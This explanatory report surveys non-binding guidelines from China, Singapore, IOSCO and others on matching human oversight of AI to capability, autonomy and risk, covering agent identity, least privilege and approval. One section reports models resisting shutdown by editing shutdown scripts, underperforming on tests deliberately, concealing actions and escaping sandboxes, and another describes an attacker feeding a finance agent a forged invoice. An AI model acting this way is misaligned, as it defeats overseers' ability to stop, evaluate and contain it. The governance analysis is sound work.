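# Human monitoring of AI systems matched to their capability under non-binding national guidelines

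## What does it mean to match human monitoring to capability, and what makes a guideline non-binding?

Human monitoring of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people watch what the system does, live or through its records, so they can step in when something goes wrong. Several governments, including those of China, Singapore, Australia, India and Japan, publish guidelines that recommend closer human control over systems that can do more, act more on their own or handle more serious matters. These guidelines carry no penalties of their own, and companies and public bodies may follow, adapt or ignore them.

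A small company might use an AI assistant to draft letters to suppliers, with a clerk reading each letter before she sends it. If the assistant gets an amount wrong, she will probably notice, and if she misses it, the supplier will write back. Then the company connects the assistant to its bank account so that it can pay invoices. The assistant is no more intelligent than before, but a wrong amount now loses the company money, and the clerk doesn't see the payments. The company needs different safeguards: a cap on each payment, an alert when a new payee appears, a person who approves large sums, and a record that somebody reads.

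### Watching, approving and stepping in

Officials who call for "human oversight" may mean several activities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divides it into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring is the continuing observation of the system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as an error rate, a legal standard or the norms of a profession. When monitoring reveals a risk, people intervene by correcting an output, halting a process, passing the case to somebody senior or retraining the system. The overseer therefore needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. A clerk who can see every payment but cannot stop one is monitoring the system but has little oversight of it.

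With approval, the system prepares a step and waits for a person's consent before taking it. This is commonly called oversight too, though some researchers object. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study in which tutors reviewed students' conversations with an AI system, reserves the word for people who watch and can step in, because routine approval "supplies no oversight at all". The argument is about concepts, but it matters in practice because a company can add approval buttons without anyone watching more closely.

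### Four degrees of human involvement

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of financial market regulators, issued a toolkit for supervising AI in May 2026. A bulletin for financial firms on the legal-news site Mondaq sets out the toolkit's four degrees of human involvement, which the accounts office can illustrate. With a human in control, the assistant cannot act on its own output, so it suggests a payment and the clerk either makes it herself or ignores the suggestion. With a human in the loop, the assistant pays once she approves. With a human on the loop, it pays unless she objects. With a human out of the loop, it pays without anyone taking part in the decision.

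The four degrees in IOSCO's scale appeared earlier, in nearly the same words, in the OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022), which credits them to aviation research. An older precursor, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), lists ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human.

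Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that moving from "in" the loop to "on" the loop is a change of kind rather than degree. The change falls between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level list, which Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reprints in a version from 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves it, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it before the computer goes ahead. Baum and Laux call the person who approves a gate and the person with a veto a switch. If the clerk is a gate and goes to lunch, payments stop until she comes back, whereas if she is a switch, they all go out.

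Monitoring also differs in when it happens. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who watches live from one who reviews the logs every week and one who sets limits before the system starts. If the assistant makes a bad payment that clears in seconds, only the live watcher can stop it. The weekly reviewer can change how the assistant behaves from then on, and the manager who set the cap has already narrowed what it could do. More monitoring can therefore mean more people, more frequent checks or earlier ones. These are not interchangeable, since adding weekly reviewers would not stop the payment.

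The degree of human involvement also applies to each decision rather than to the machine as a whole. In an example from Baum and Laux, one car gives its driver three different roles. It asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react.

That may be part of why people find the degrees hard to assign. When the OECD tested its framework in a 2021 survey, it received 151 complete classifications of seven example systems. Average agreement on a system's level of autonomy was only 56 percent, though the question had just three possible answers. For a credit-scoring system, agreement was in the lowest band, at 50 percent or less. Yet an OECD (2022) presentation of the framework lists its credit-scoring example as "human on-the-loop" without qualification. A bank could use the same scoring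 software while requiring a loan officer to approve each decision, allowing the officer to veto decisions, or doing neither, so the level of autonomy can't be determined from the software alone.

### Capability, autonomy and harm

Guidelines that tie monitoring to "capability" often fold three things into that word. Capability is what a system can do, as tests or use reveal it. Autonomy is how much the system may do without a person's approval. Harm is what a mistake costs, who bears the cost and whether anyone can undo it. The IOSCO toolkit, as Mondaq summarises it, keeps them fairly well apart. Supervisors look at the nature and complexity of the system, then at the level of human oversight, then at the damage an incident could do to clients, the market and the firm. (Complexity is not quite capability. IOSCO's worry there is that people cannot diagnose a system they cannot interpret.)

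Autonomy is the property people most often mistake for capability, since the two tend to rise together in commercial products. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks in several steps with software tools, and the same agent can consult its user before every step or report back only at the end. They contrast an agent that has only a calculator and runs all day without supervision with an agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy but can do much less. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so they use a measure of an agent's skill to judge what it is permitted to do.

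A small grid shows what follows for monitoring. "Frontier model" here means a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

| | Few permissions | Many permissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak system** | A spelling checker that underlines words. Almost no monitoring. | A simple program that matches invoices to orders and pays whatever matches. A payment cap, alerts, a daily check of the records. |
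| **Capable system** | A frontier model that drafts contracts but cannot send or file them. The lawyer who reads the draft is the check. | An agent built on a frontier model that negotiates with suppliers, signs and pays. Approval for large steps, live monitoring, a means of stopping it. |

The invoice program needs closer monitoring than the contract drafter, even though the drafter is more capable, because the invoice program makes basic mistakes while handling the company's money.

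This comparison has limits, because a permission is a software restriction that holds only as long as the system cannot get around it. Mondaq reports that IOSCO itself points to frontier models that can find security weaknesses, chain them together and exploit them without human help. Such a model might reach more than its owner intended, even with few permissions. Capability also makes errors harder to catch, because a wrong clause stands out less in a fluent draft than in a clumsy one, and the lawyer can catch it only if she reads the draft. So capability matters for monitoring even where autonomy is low, but it is not the only factor.

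Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, describe in *Separating Capability from Permission* how the company's reviewers can consider an AI system's capability, autonomy and risk together. Reviewers grade each system on two five-level scales, one for capability (what it can do) and one for autonomy (what it may do). The capability grade sets a ceiling on the autonomy grade. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and lower the autonomy until it is. If the risk is still too high at the lowest level, where people do the work and use the system only as a tool, the company should not deploy the system in that form.

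Two systems in use illustrate the method. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It could run whole repairs unsupervised, which is level four, but the company keeps it at level three, where a person approves the consequential steps, because a bad repair can corrupt downstream data systems. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells, drawing on the roughly 20,000 field reports that engineers must review each year. It is capable of level three but stays at level two, where it only gives advice, because its answers often have no independent record to check them against and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

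In the first case, each component of the data system rated only level three, but the assembled system rated level four because it could chain diagnosis and repair towards one goal. Grading only the components would have understated the system's capability. The paper is modest evidence because it covers two systems at one company, described by the company's own staff. It shows that an organisation can separate capability from permission in practice, but it doesn't establish whether the company picked the right levels.

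*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues for grading oversight by autonomy, because rules that treat a fixed workflow and an independently acting agent alike will either burden the workflow needlessly or leave the agent without enough oversight. "Matched to capability" is therefore best read as shorthand for matched to what a system can do, what it may do without being asked, and what happens if it errs.

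### Laws, standards, guidelines and promises

A government or company can use several kinds of text to say how human monitoring should match an AI system's capability. These texts differ more in whose authority backs them than in their wording.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it addresses | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator using powers the legislature gave it | Everyone in the class it names | Fines, orders to stop, court cases |
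| Mandatory standard | A standards body or ministry, with a law behind it | Makers, sellers or operators of the product or service | The penalties of that law, often including a bar on sale |
| Recommended standard | A standards body, usually with industry experts | Any organisation that chooses to adopt it | No penalty; perhaps a lost certificate or contract |
| Guideline | A ministry, regulator or international body | Developers, users of AI or other officials | No penalty of its own |
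| Company commitment | The company | The company itself, before the public | Criticism and lost trust; the company can also rewrite it |

The word "standard" causes the most confusion, because it can mean either a rule that a manufacturer must meet or a document it can ignore. China numbers its mandatory national standards with the prefix GB and its recommended ones with GB/T. A guide for policymakers from Digital Regulation lists the Council of Europe's convention on AI among binding instruments and contrasts it with Singapore's voluntary frameworks. But the convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it and reaches companies mainly through national law, whereas the EU's AI Act binds companies directly.

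IOSCO's toolkit is a clear example of a non-binding text. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes its tools as non-binding and non-prescriptive, and they are meant for the supervisors who examine banks and brokers rather than for the firms themselves. The toolkit gives supervisors questions they might ask a firm and indicators to watch. IOSCO intends it to complement national frameworks, not replace them, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026).

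Even when a guideline is non-binding, other laws still apply to the conduct it covers. According to Mondaq's summary, IOSCO stresses that firms remain responsible for their financial products and services whether or not they use AI. If a broker's unmonitored AI system gives clients unsuitable advice, the broker is responsible for that advice under ordinary financial rules, but not for failing to use the toolkit.

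### Developers and deployers

Who should do the monitoring depends on who built the system and who runs it. The developer builds a model or system, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. Baum and Laux take a similar pair of roles from the EU's AI Act, which calls the first a "provider" and includes companies that commission a system and then place it on the market. In the accounts office, the firm that made the assistant is the developer and the company that connected it to the bank is the deployer. ExxonMobil is both the developer and the deployer of its two systems.

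A developer's duties cover what it can do before release and for all its customers: testing what the model is capable of, building in logs and a way to stop it, and publishing its known limits. The deployer is responsible for the particular use. It decides which accounts the assistant can reach, which payments need approval, and whether the clerk has the time and authority to refuse one. Most guidelines on human oversight address deployers because the degree of human involvement is finally settled in use. Some address developers instead. The G7 group of large economies, for example, runs a voluntary reporting framework for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD lists this framework among its AI initiatives.

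How developers and deployers divide responsibility depends on the product. When many customers use the same ready-made model, the OECD considers the developer best placed to manage most of the model's own risks. Much of that work passes to the customer if the customer retrains or adapts the model. Developers also shape autonomy more than this division suggests. Feng and colleagues address their five levels of autonomy to the people who design agents, and a deployer can hardly require approval before each payment if the product has no approval step.

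Capability can change without the deployer doing anything. A developer may replace the model behind the writing assistant with a stronger one while the bank permissions stay unchanged. If a guideline on matching monitoring to capability is addressed only to deployers, it depends on them learning about such updates.

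## How does China's framework set the level of human control?

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The framework has no legal force. It recommends that organisations grade the risks of an AI system and match their safeguards to the grade. For AI agents, it adds separate controls, including a person's approval before an agent carries out a high-risk operation. The grade depends on the whole system and its setting, while the need for approval depends on the specific operation. The company that builds or runs the system makes many of the judgements about grading and approval.

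The standards committee TC260 signed the text. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, the committee worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and brought in research institutes, companies and the regulator's own technical centre.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with five principles and a long list of risks, followed by chapters on technical countermeasures and governance. It then gives guidelines for four groups: people who develop models, people who build and deploy applications, people who operate them and people who use them. This division is finer than one between developers and deployers. In the accounts office, the person who connected the payment assistant to the bank, the person who runs it and the clerk each get their own guidelines. Three appendices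 cover risk grading, agent management and the meaning of trustworthy AI, and the one on agents is three times as long as the one on grading.

### Three versions in three years

TC260 has revised the framework every September. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) dealt mainly with flaws inside AI systems and dangers in their use, according to the law scholar Wen Yuheng in a television interview that appears in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). But it also said that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself and competes with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Version 2.0 came out in September 2025, and Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, called it a significant upgrade. It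 kept the structure of the first version and introduced principles for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a bulletin from SESEC, Europe's standardisation expert in China. It also added effects on employment and ethics, and the principle on preventing loss of control. Version 3.0 keeps the grading and that principle, and turns to agents. Its catalogue of risks now has separate headings for agents and for "embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

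Wen attributes the change to what AI systems now do. Earlier models answered questions, and a person decided whether to act on the answer. That person could catch a wrong answer without anyone having designed a check. An agent carries out the task itself, so a mistake can trigger a payment or move a machine. Much of what version 3.0 recommends for agents deliberately restores a human check.

### How the grading works

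Under the framework's second principle, an organisation follows how AI is developing and analyses the risks inside the technology, those that arise in its use and those that spread from it into society. It then grades these risks by application scenario, level of intelligence, scale of use and similar dimensions, and matches its countermeasures to the grade. The principle also calls for continuous adjustment, with governance that "runs alongside" the technology.

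The three named factors only loosely match the earlier distinction between capability, autonomy and harm. One of them, scenario, is mostly about harm. The law firm Han Kun illustrates this in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）*, a guide to the legal treatment of robots published on Mondaq, by considering the same model in three settings. A household robot that mistakes one family member for another may invade someone's privacy or hurt somebody. In a hospital, a similar mistake can disrupt treatment and trigger the rules on medical devices. In a factory where people and machines share the floor, a misjudgement is a workplace safety issue. The model is equally capable in all three settings, and Han Kun's lawyers use the setting to decide how strict the controls should be.

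Scale also concerns harm, specifically how widely it spreads. A bad answer from an assistant in one office affects a few suppliers, whereas the same fault in a product on millions of phones may reach all their owners before anyone has counted the complaints.

Of the three factors, "level of intelligence" comes closest to capability. It could mean how well a system reasons, how much it does unaided, or both, and permissions are not a separate factor. A company that took "intelligence" to mean reasoning ability alone could give the same score to a model that only drafts contracts and an agent that uses the same model to sign them. TC260's catalogue of risks is a reason not to read it so narrowly. It warns about agents that can reach a network, run programs and handle files. If the limits on the model's behaviour, its isolation and the real-time monitoring are too weak, faulty reasoning can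 turn directly into real operations. So a company that follows the whole document, and not just the list of factors, has reason to watch an agent more closely as its permissions grow.

The principle gives the factors no weights, and the choice of weights matters. Suppose, as an illustration, that a company scores each factor from one to five. A shop's chatbot with 50 million customers might score one for scenario, three for intelligence and five for scale. An agent that uses the same model to adjust valves in a single chemical plant might score five, three and one. Both systems get a three if the company averages the scores, and a five if it takes the highest.

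Either way, the two systems get the same grade, though they need quite different supervision. The plant needs an operator to approve valve changes before they happen. The chatbot sends far too many replies for staff to approve each one, so the shop needs staff who read samples of its conversations and can switch it off when something goes wrong. A single grade can show how much supervision a system needs, but a company has to look at the factor that produced the grade to choose the kind of supervision.

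The scale has five levels and uses three factors, as it did in version 2.0, although *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, counts the scale among the additions in version 3.0. Neither the principle nor the official and press accounts of the framework make clear whether Appendix 1 now ties each level to a particular degree of human control. It is therefore unsafe to assume that level four means approval before every action or that level two means a weekly look at the records.

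Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, describes three checks on the grade in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. The company assesses itself, a third party verifies the assessment, and regulators spot-check some cases. Li also says that the content and scope of the tests should change as the technology does. If a company learns that the developer has swapped in a stronger model, it can repeat its assessment and tighten its monitoring.

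In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, says that routine professional testing still falls short in several areas, including contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. Even if a company grades its system in good faith and has the grade verified, both the company and the verifier may therefore miss weaknesses in these areas.

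### An agent from first login to retirement

Appendix 2, by contrast, follows an agent through its life cycle. OhmyNews, whose commentary gives the fullest account of the appendix, compares the steps to how a firm handles an employee. The firm hires someone, delegates authority, signs off on important decisions and collects the keys when the person leaves. The payment assistant in the accounts office can go through the same stages.

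First, the company gives the agent a unique identity. If the assistant pays invoices through the clerk's login, the bank's records will show the clerk making every payment, and nobody can tell whether she or the software sent a bad one. TC260 lists stolen credentials, impersonation and excessive authority among the risks of agents. China has also issued a standard for agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, according to OhmyNews. The GB/Z prefix marks a guidance document, so this standard is also voluntary.

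The next rule is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The assistant should be able to read invoices and pay known suppliers, but not to add new ones or open the payroll. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, the second half of a guide by practising lawyers for companies that use agents, suggests limiting access by task, time and context. It also warns about inherited permissions. An employee who may see one group of customers should not be able to reach the rest through an agent, and an agent that calls on a second agent should not hand over all its own permissions. Least privilege also makes monitoring easier, because a person has fewer things to look for when an agent has fewer permissions.

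Under Appendix 2, a person should approve high-risk operations. This puts a human in the loop, but only for some steps. The assistant might pay a regular electricity bill without asking but stop before sending a large sum to a new account. This is sensible, because a clerk who has to approve everything will soon approve without reading. It also means that human control depends heavily on distinguishing ordinary steps from high-risk ones correctly. The lawyers list payments, deletion of data, bulk exports, messages to outsiders and changes to permissions as high-impact operations. For these they recommend extra authentication, a second authorisation, or leaving the step to a person altogether.

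Human approval can fail even when it is required for the right decisions. The first half of the same guide, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, describes a finance assistant that an attacker has fed a forged invoice. The assistant recommends an urgent payment, and the manager, who trusts its explanation, approves the transfer. The company loses the money despite following its procedure, and the record will make the manager look responsible because she took the last step. An approver needs a way to check the invoice without relying on the assistant, such as calling the supplier. The guide also advises companies to audit whether approvals work, since staff who have come to rely on a system tend to click "confirm" mechanically.

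Records make such an audit possible. The lawyers suggest that a company record who granted an agent each permission, why, how far it extends and when it expires. While the agent runs, they suggest counting unusual tool calls, repeated attempts after a failure, requests beyond its authority and the share of its proposals that people reject, among other things. The rejection rate helps assess both the agent and the people reviewing its work. If a clerk has rejected none of an AI assistant's 4,000 proposed payments, the assistant may be excellent, or she may have stopped reading them. Including a few deliberately wrong invoices would show whether she is still checking.

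The framework covers an agent's retirement, when the company revokes its credentials and stops any processes it left running. Otherwise, the agent's bank login may still work after staff have switched to a new agent and stopped checking the old one, and anyone who finds the login can use it with nobody watching.

These steps are already common practice in computer account security. This is a strength, because companies know how to issue an identity and revoke a password, and an inspector can check whether they did. The framework's fifth principle is harder to carry out.

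### "Always under human control"

The English title of that principle is "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". It begins by identifying "loss of control over agents' behaviour" as a prominent risk, calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and ends with the aim to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (both phrases translated from the Chinese text). The 2024 and 2025 texts also raised loss of control, but they described a future AI that seeks power, while the 2026 principle refers to agents, which companies already sell.

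A box in the catalogue of risks explains the worry with industry incidents. TC260 cites reports of models that refused a user's instruction to stop and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue the task. It cites others that recognised a test and then deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation result. It also cites models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems while trying to raise their test scores. The box gives no names, figures or sources, so it is better evidence of the drafters' concerns than of how often such incidents happen. The dangers are not confined to one country's models. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a testing sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

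Each kind of incident damages a different part of the scheme. If a model performs below its ability in tests, the company may grade it too low and so monitor it too little. If it disables its own shutdown, the person monitoring it can't use the switch to stop it. If it escapes its isolation, its access is no longer limited to what least privilege allows. TC260 similarly concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt a system and to trust their safety tests.

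This weakens any scheme that sets the level of control from a grade alone. It is also a reason to keep some safeguards outside the model, where they don't depend on its cooperation. For robots, Han Kun's lawyers recommend limits on speed and force that do not depend on the model's judgement, and a safe state that the machine enters when its sensors disagree. They add that a model's estimate of its own confidence should never be the only ground for a dangerous action. The payment cap in the accounts office is the same kind of safeguard, as long as the bank enforces it and the assistant can't change it.

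The principle gives companies little practical guidance. It sets no response time and no test for whether a system is still under control. Its inclusion among the principles matters mainly as a direction for later standards, and the regulator appears to take it seriously. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called on 1 September for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems.

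### The agent policy and its "final decision"

On 8 May 2026, four months before version 3.0, the Cyberspace Administration and other government departments issued a policy devoted to agents. According to Mondaq, it contains governance principles, minimum safety requirements and a scheme for classifying and grading agents. Outlook India reports that it names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should learn about the decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the authority to make the final decision.

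The words "final decision" fit two very different arrangements. If a travel-booking agent on a phone shows its owner a ticket and waits for her consent, she has the final decision as a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense. If the agent tells her that it will buy the ticket in two minutes unless she objects, she may also have the final decision, as a switch, but only if she looks at her phone in time. A third agent might buy the ticket and inform her afterwards, in which case she perhaps still has the final decision if the ticket is refundable, but plainly not otherwise. On this reading, the policy rules out an agent that never tells her and one whose purchases she cannot prevent or undo, and a designer can choose among the rest.

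The user's right to the final decision also protects her authority over what the agent does for her, even if she is a consumer with no training. In Appendix 2, the person with authority is somebody a company appoints to approve an agent's risky operations. The two can conflict when an agent serves a customer on a company's behalf. For example, a traveller may want a refund that the airline's agent is ready to grant, but her right to the final decision can hardly include spending the airline's money if the airline requires one of its own staff to approve the refund.

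Chinese companies have since promised a softer version of the same idea. On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a self-discipline pact on agents, according to *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. They promised to set up risk assessment, monitoring in operation, controls on behaviour and automatic cut-offs for abnormal activity. Users are to have final control over "important matters". Limiting user control in this way makes the promise practical, since few people want to confirm every search their assistant runs, but it leaves open who decides what is important.

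TC260 also published guidelines on ethics and safety (TC260-005) on 19 May 2026. Like the framework, they are recommendations.

### What is recommended and what is compulsory

Press reports are sometimes unclear about whether these texts are binding. Outlook India says the May policy contains "rules" that "require" things of developers, while lawyers on Mondaq more accurately call it a policy document that shows where regulation is heading. The status of version 3.0 is clearer. Wen says in China Daily that it is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies.

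Other rules already bind companies, whether or not they follow the framework. Han Kun's lawyers point to the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which cover the prevention of discrimination and the quality of training data. When a model goes into a physical product, product quality law and industry rules also apply. Two recommended standards, GB/T 45652—2025 on training data security and GB/T 45674—2025 on data labelling security, give technical guidance, but complying with them does not prove that a product suits its purpose.

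| Text | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | Risk grading, safeguards to match, human approval of agents' high-risk operations | Recommended |
| TC260-005 | Ethics and safety of AI | Recommended |
| Agent policy of May 2026 | Detecting and stopping improper behaviour, informing users, leaving them the final decision | Government policy, not a law |
| GB/T 45652—2025 and GB/T 45674—2025 | Security of training data and of data labelling | Recommended standards |
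| Interim Measures on generative AI | Among other things, discrimination and the quality of training data | Compulsory |
| Product and industry rules | The device, treatment or workplace in which the AI operates | Compulsory |
| National standard for agent safety | Agents | Compulsory once in force; still in drafting |

Some companies must also file their models or algorithms with the authorities. Han Kun's lawyers caution that a filing does not certify everything built on the model or algorithm. The filing may cover a different version of the model or tests done under different conditions, and a robot's maker is responsible for what the whole machine does. Companies also cannot use contracts with one another to remove their legal responsibilities.

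A company can also face legal consequences under general law for missing human control. Mondaq gives the example of a customer-service agent that should only look up orders but issues refunds because its permissions are too broad. If the company set no reasonable limits and required no approval, it may face claims for breach of contract or for damages, and penalties if personal data were involved. The framework recommends both least privilege and approval, and the company would have to explain why it skipped them.

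### What a company can follow and what it must decide

Some of the framework is specific enough for a company to implement immediately and for an outsider to verify. An inspector can check whether each agent has its own identity or shares a login, and whether a retired agent's credentials still work. Least privilege takes more judgement, but an inspector can compare the access an agent has with the access it has used in the past month and ask about the difference.

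The level of human control is much less settled. A company has to decide which operations count as high-risk, how to combine the three factors, and whether a given grade calls for a person to approve the operation, watch it live or read the records later. The lawyers' guide on Mondaq even advises companies to draw up their own grading standard and gives a four-level scale as an example, although its first half draws on version 2.0 of the framework, which already had five levels.

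The lawyers put agents that only read, such as one that summarises internal documents, at the lowest level. The second level covers agents that draft an email or a work order for a person to submit. The third covers agents that use several internal systems or handle sensitive data, and the fourth covers those that can seriously affect a person's money, safety or legal position, for instance by making payments, giving advice on treatment or granting credit. Separately, the lawyers match human involvement to risk. Low-risk uses get spot checks after the fact, medium-risk uses get a person's confirmation at key points, and high-risk or irreversible ones get prior approval, review by two people or manual execution.

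Private advisers wrote this scale, though a reader might hope to find one like it in a national guideline. It still leaves hard cases. A customer-service agent that handles orders belongs on the third level, and an agent that makes automatic payments belongs on the fourth. An agent that answers complaints and refunds small sums fits both levels. One company might let it refund up to 100 yuan and then check a sample of its refunds every week, while a competitor has a person approve each refund, and both could say that they had matched the control to the risk.

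There is a good case for leaving this open, because a rule that suits a hospital would not suit a shop, and a detailed table from September 2026 might be out of date by the next revision. Wen argues in China Daily that the level of safety measures should depend on the specific risks that emerge as people innovate, rather than on a fixed balance between safety and innovation. OhmyNews expects the detail to be added at lower levels, as the framework feeds into national standards, then industry rules, and then the way companies grade their own systems. On that view, the framework itself should be general.

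In the meantime, the company that assigns the grade also pays for the people a higher grade would require, so it can save on wages by rating a risk medium instead of high. Third-party verification and spot checks are meant to discourage this. But if the company wrote its own scale, a verifier can confirm that the company applied it correctly and still have no basis for calling the scale too lenient. A regulator could use the framework to object to an agent that has no identity or a bank transfer that nobody approved, but it would have a weaker case against the weekly sample of refunds.

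For this reason the framework is most specific about agents, where it names particular controls, and least specific about how a risk level determines the degree of human involvement, which is the purpose of the grading. Industry bodies have begun to work on the earlier step of measuring capability. *人工智能 智能体能力分级与评测方法* (2026), a draft standard from Shanghai's AI industry association (上海市人工智能行业协会), covers the grading and testing of agents' capability. A shared scale could give "level of intelligence" the same meaning across companies, if its tests prove reliable.

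## How do the guidelines of Singapore, Australia, India and Japan set it?

None of these four countries makes capability the main reason for closer human monitoring. Singapore's guidelines start from the harm a system could do and, for agents, from what the agent has permission to do. Australia's base monitoring on autonomy and stakes, and Japan's on the size and likelihood of the risk. India's also use risk but leave the scale for later work. Where the guidelines do consider capability, they mostly treat it as a reason for developers to test more. A shared measure of agents' capability, such as the one Shanghai's industry association is drafting, would therefore help a company in these countries with only a small part of what it has to decide.

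### Singapore: how likely and how bad

Singapore began with the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), which its Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) wrote to turn ethical principles into steps that companies could follow. Part of the framework covers how involved a person should be in a decision that an AI system helps to make. *Singapore's AI Governance Framework*, a blog post by greentfrapp (2019), lists the framework's three arrangements from most human control to least. With a human in the loop, a person keeps full control and the system may offer suggestions. With a human over the loop, the person keeps partial control and can adjust the system's parameters. With a human out of the loop, the system has full control and nobody can override it.

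Singapore's labels do not quite match the four degrees in IOSCO's toolkit. A clerk who reads a suggestion and then makes the payment herself is "in control" for IOSCO and "in the loop" for Singapore. Singapore's "over the loop" is close to IOSCO's "on the loop", but it involves adjusting parameters rather than vetoing payments. For example, a clerk might lower the assistant's payment cap because the morning's invoices looked odd, without stopping any one of them.

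A company chooses among the three by considering how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be and how likely it is. Suppose that a shop's website recommends the wrong shoes one time in five, and each time a customer loses ten seconds. A bank's payment system errs only once in 10,000 transfers, but each error costs a customer 50,000 dollars, an average of five dollars a transfer. The bank's system therefore deserves much more human attention, even though it errs less often. Harm to individuals matters most here, and *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a one-page guide from PDPC, identifies it as the harm to minimise.

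The second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published on 21 January 2020, says companies could also consider the nature of the harm, whether it can be reversed, and whether human involvement is practical in operation. It also explains that the person over the loop has a supervisory role. According to Computer Weekly, Singapore's DBS Bank used the matrix for a model that looks for money laundering. The bank put a person over the loop and let the model make decisions about transactions.

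Feasibility is an awkward factor because it can reduce human involvement without reducing the harm. A company with too many decisions for its staff to review could take feasibility into account and conclude either that it should not automate them or that it may automate them without review.

Under the matrix, greater capability can also weaken the case for human involvement, which may surprise a reader of the Chinese framework. A more capable system usually makes fewer mistakes at the same task, so the probability of harm falls. By this reasoning, a bank that replaced its payment model with a better one could reduce human involvement. It would need more only if it also gave the better model harder or more serious work, as banks often do in practice. PDPC's scale therefore depends on what people use a system for, and greater capability can raise or lower the level of human involvement.

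### What an agent may do

An agent takes many steps, some trivial and some grave, so a single position on a matrix describes it poorly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* therefore considers both the agent's powers and its individual actions. Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the framework on 22 January 2026 and updated it on 20 May. The framework is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

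IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space, which IMDA also calls "authority" or "capabilities", is the range of actions the agent is permitted to take, and it depends mainly on the agent's tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide when and how to act, and it depends on the agent's instructions and on how much people are involved. A Singaporean company that matches its oversight to an agent's "capabilities" in this sense is matching it to the agent's permissions, and may learn nothing about how well the model reasons.

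The authority lists factors that a company should consider when assessing an agent. Some affect how bad a failure would be: how much error is acceptable in the field, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo the changes. For example, a company can easily move a meeting booked at the wrong time, but it can't take back an email to a client. Other factors affect how likely a failure is, including the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its access to outside systems. Outside access makes failures potentially worse because the agent can leak data, and more likely because an attacker can feed it false instructions. The May update added the use of other companies' agents and the complexity of the whole system as factors, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance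 Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

IMDA's factors do not include the strength of the underlying model. The closest is task complexity, which describes the job rather than the model. If a company gave a weak model and a strong one the same task, tools and instructions, the two agents would look the same on IMDA's list, even though the weak one would fail far more often. The company would discover this difference through testing before release, which IMDA also recommends.

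IMDA wants a company to limit what an agent can do before assigning anyone to monitor it. The company can withhold tools the agent may not need, such as web search for a coding assistant that already has up-to-date documentation. It can also write a fixed procedure for the agent to follow, which leaves the agent fewer choices, and run risky work, such as executing code, in a closed environment. The company should have a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

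Each agent should have its own identity, as in China's Appendix 2. IMDA adds that the company may need to tie this identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and should record whether the agent is acting for itself or for a particular user. Users should not be able to give the agent more authority than they have themselves.

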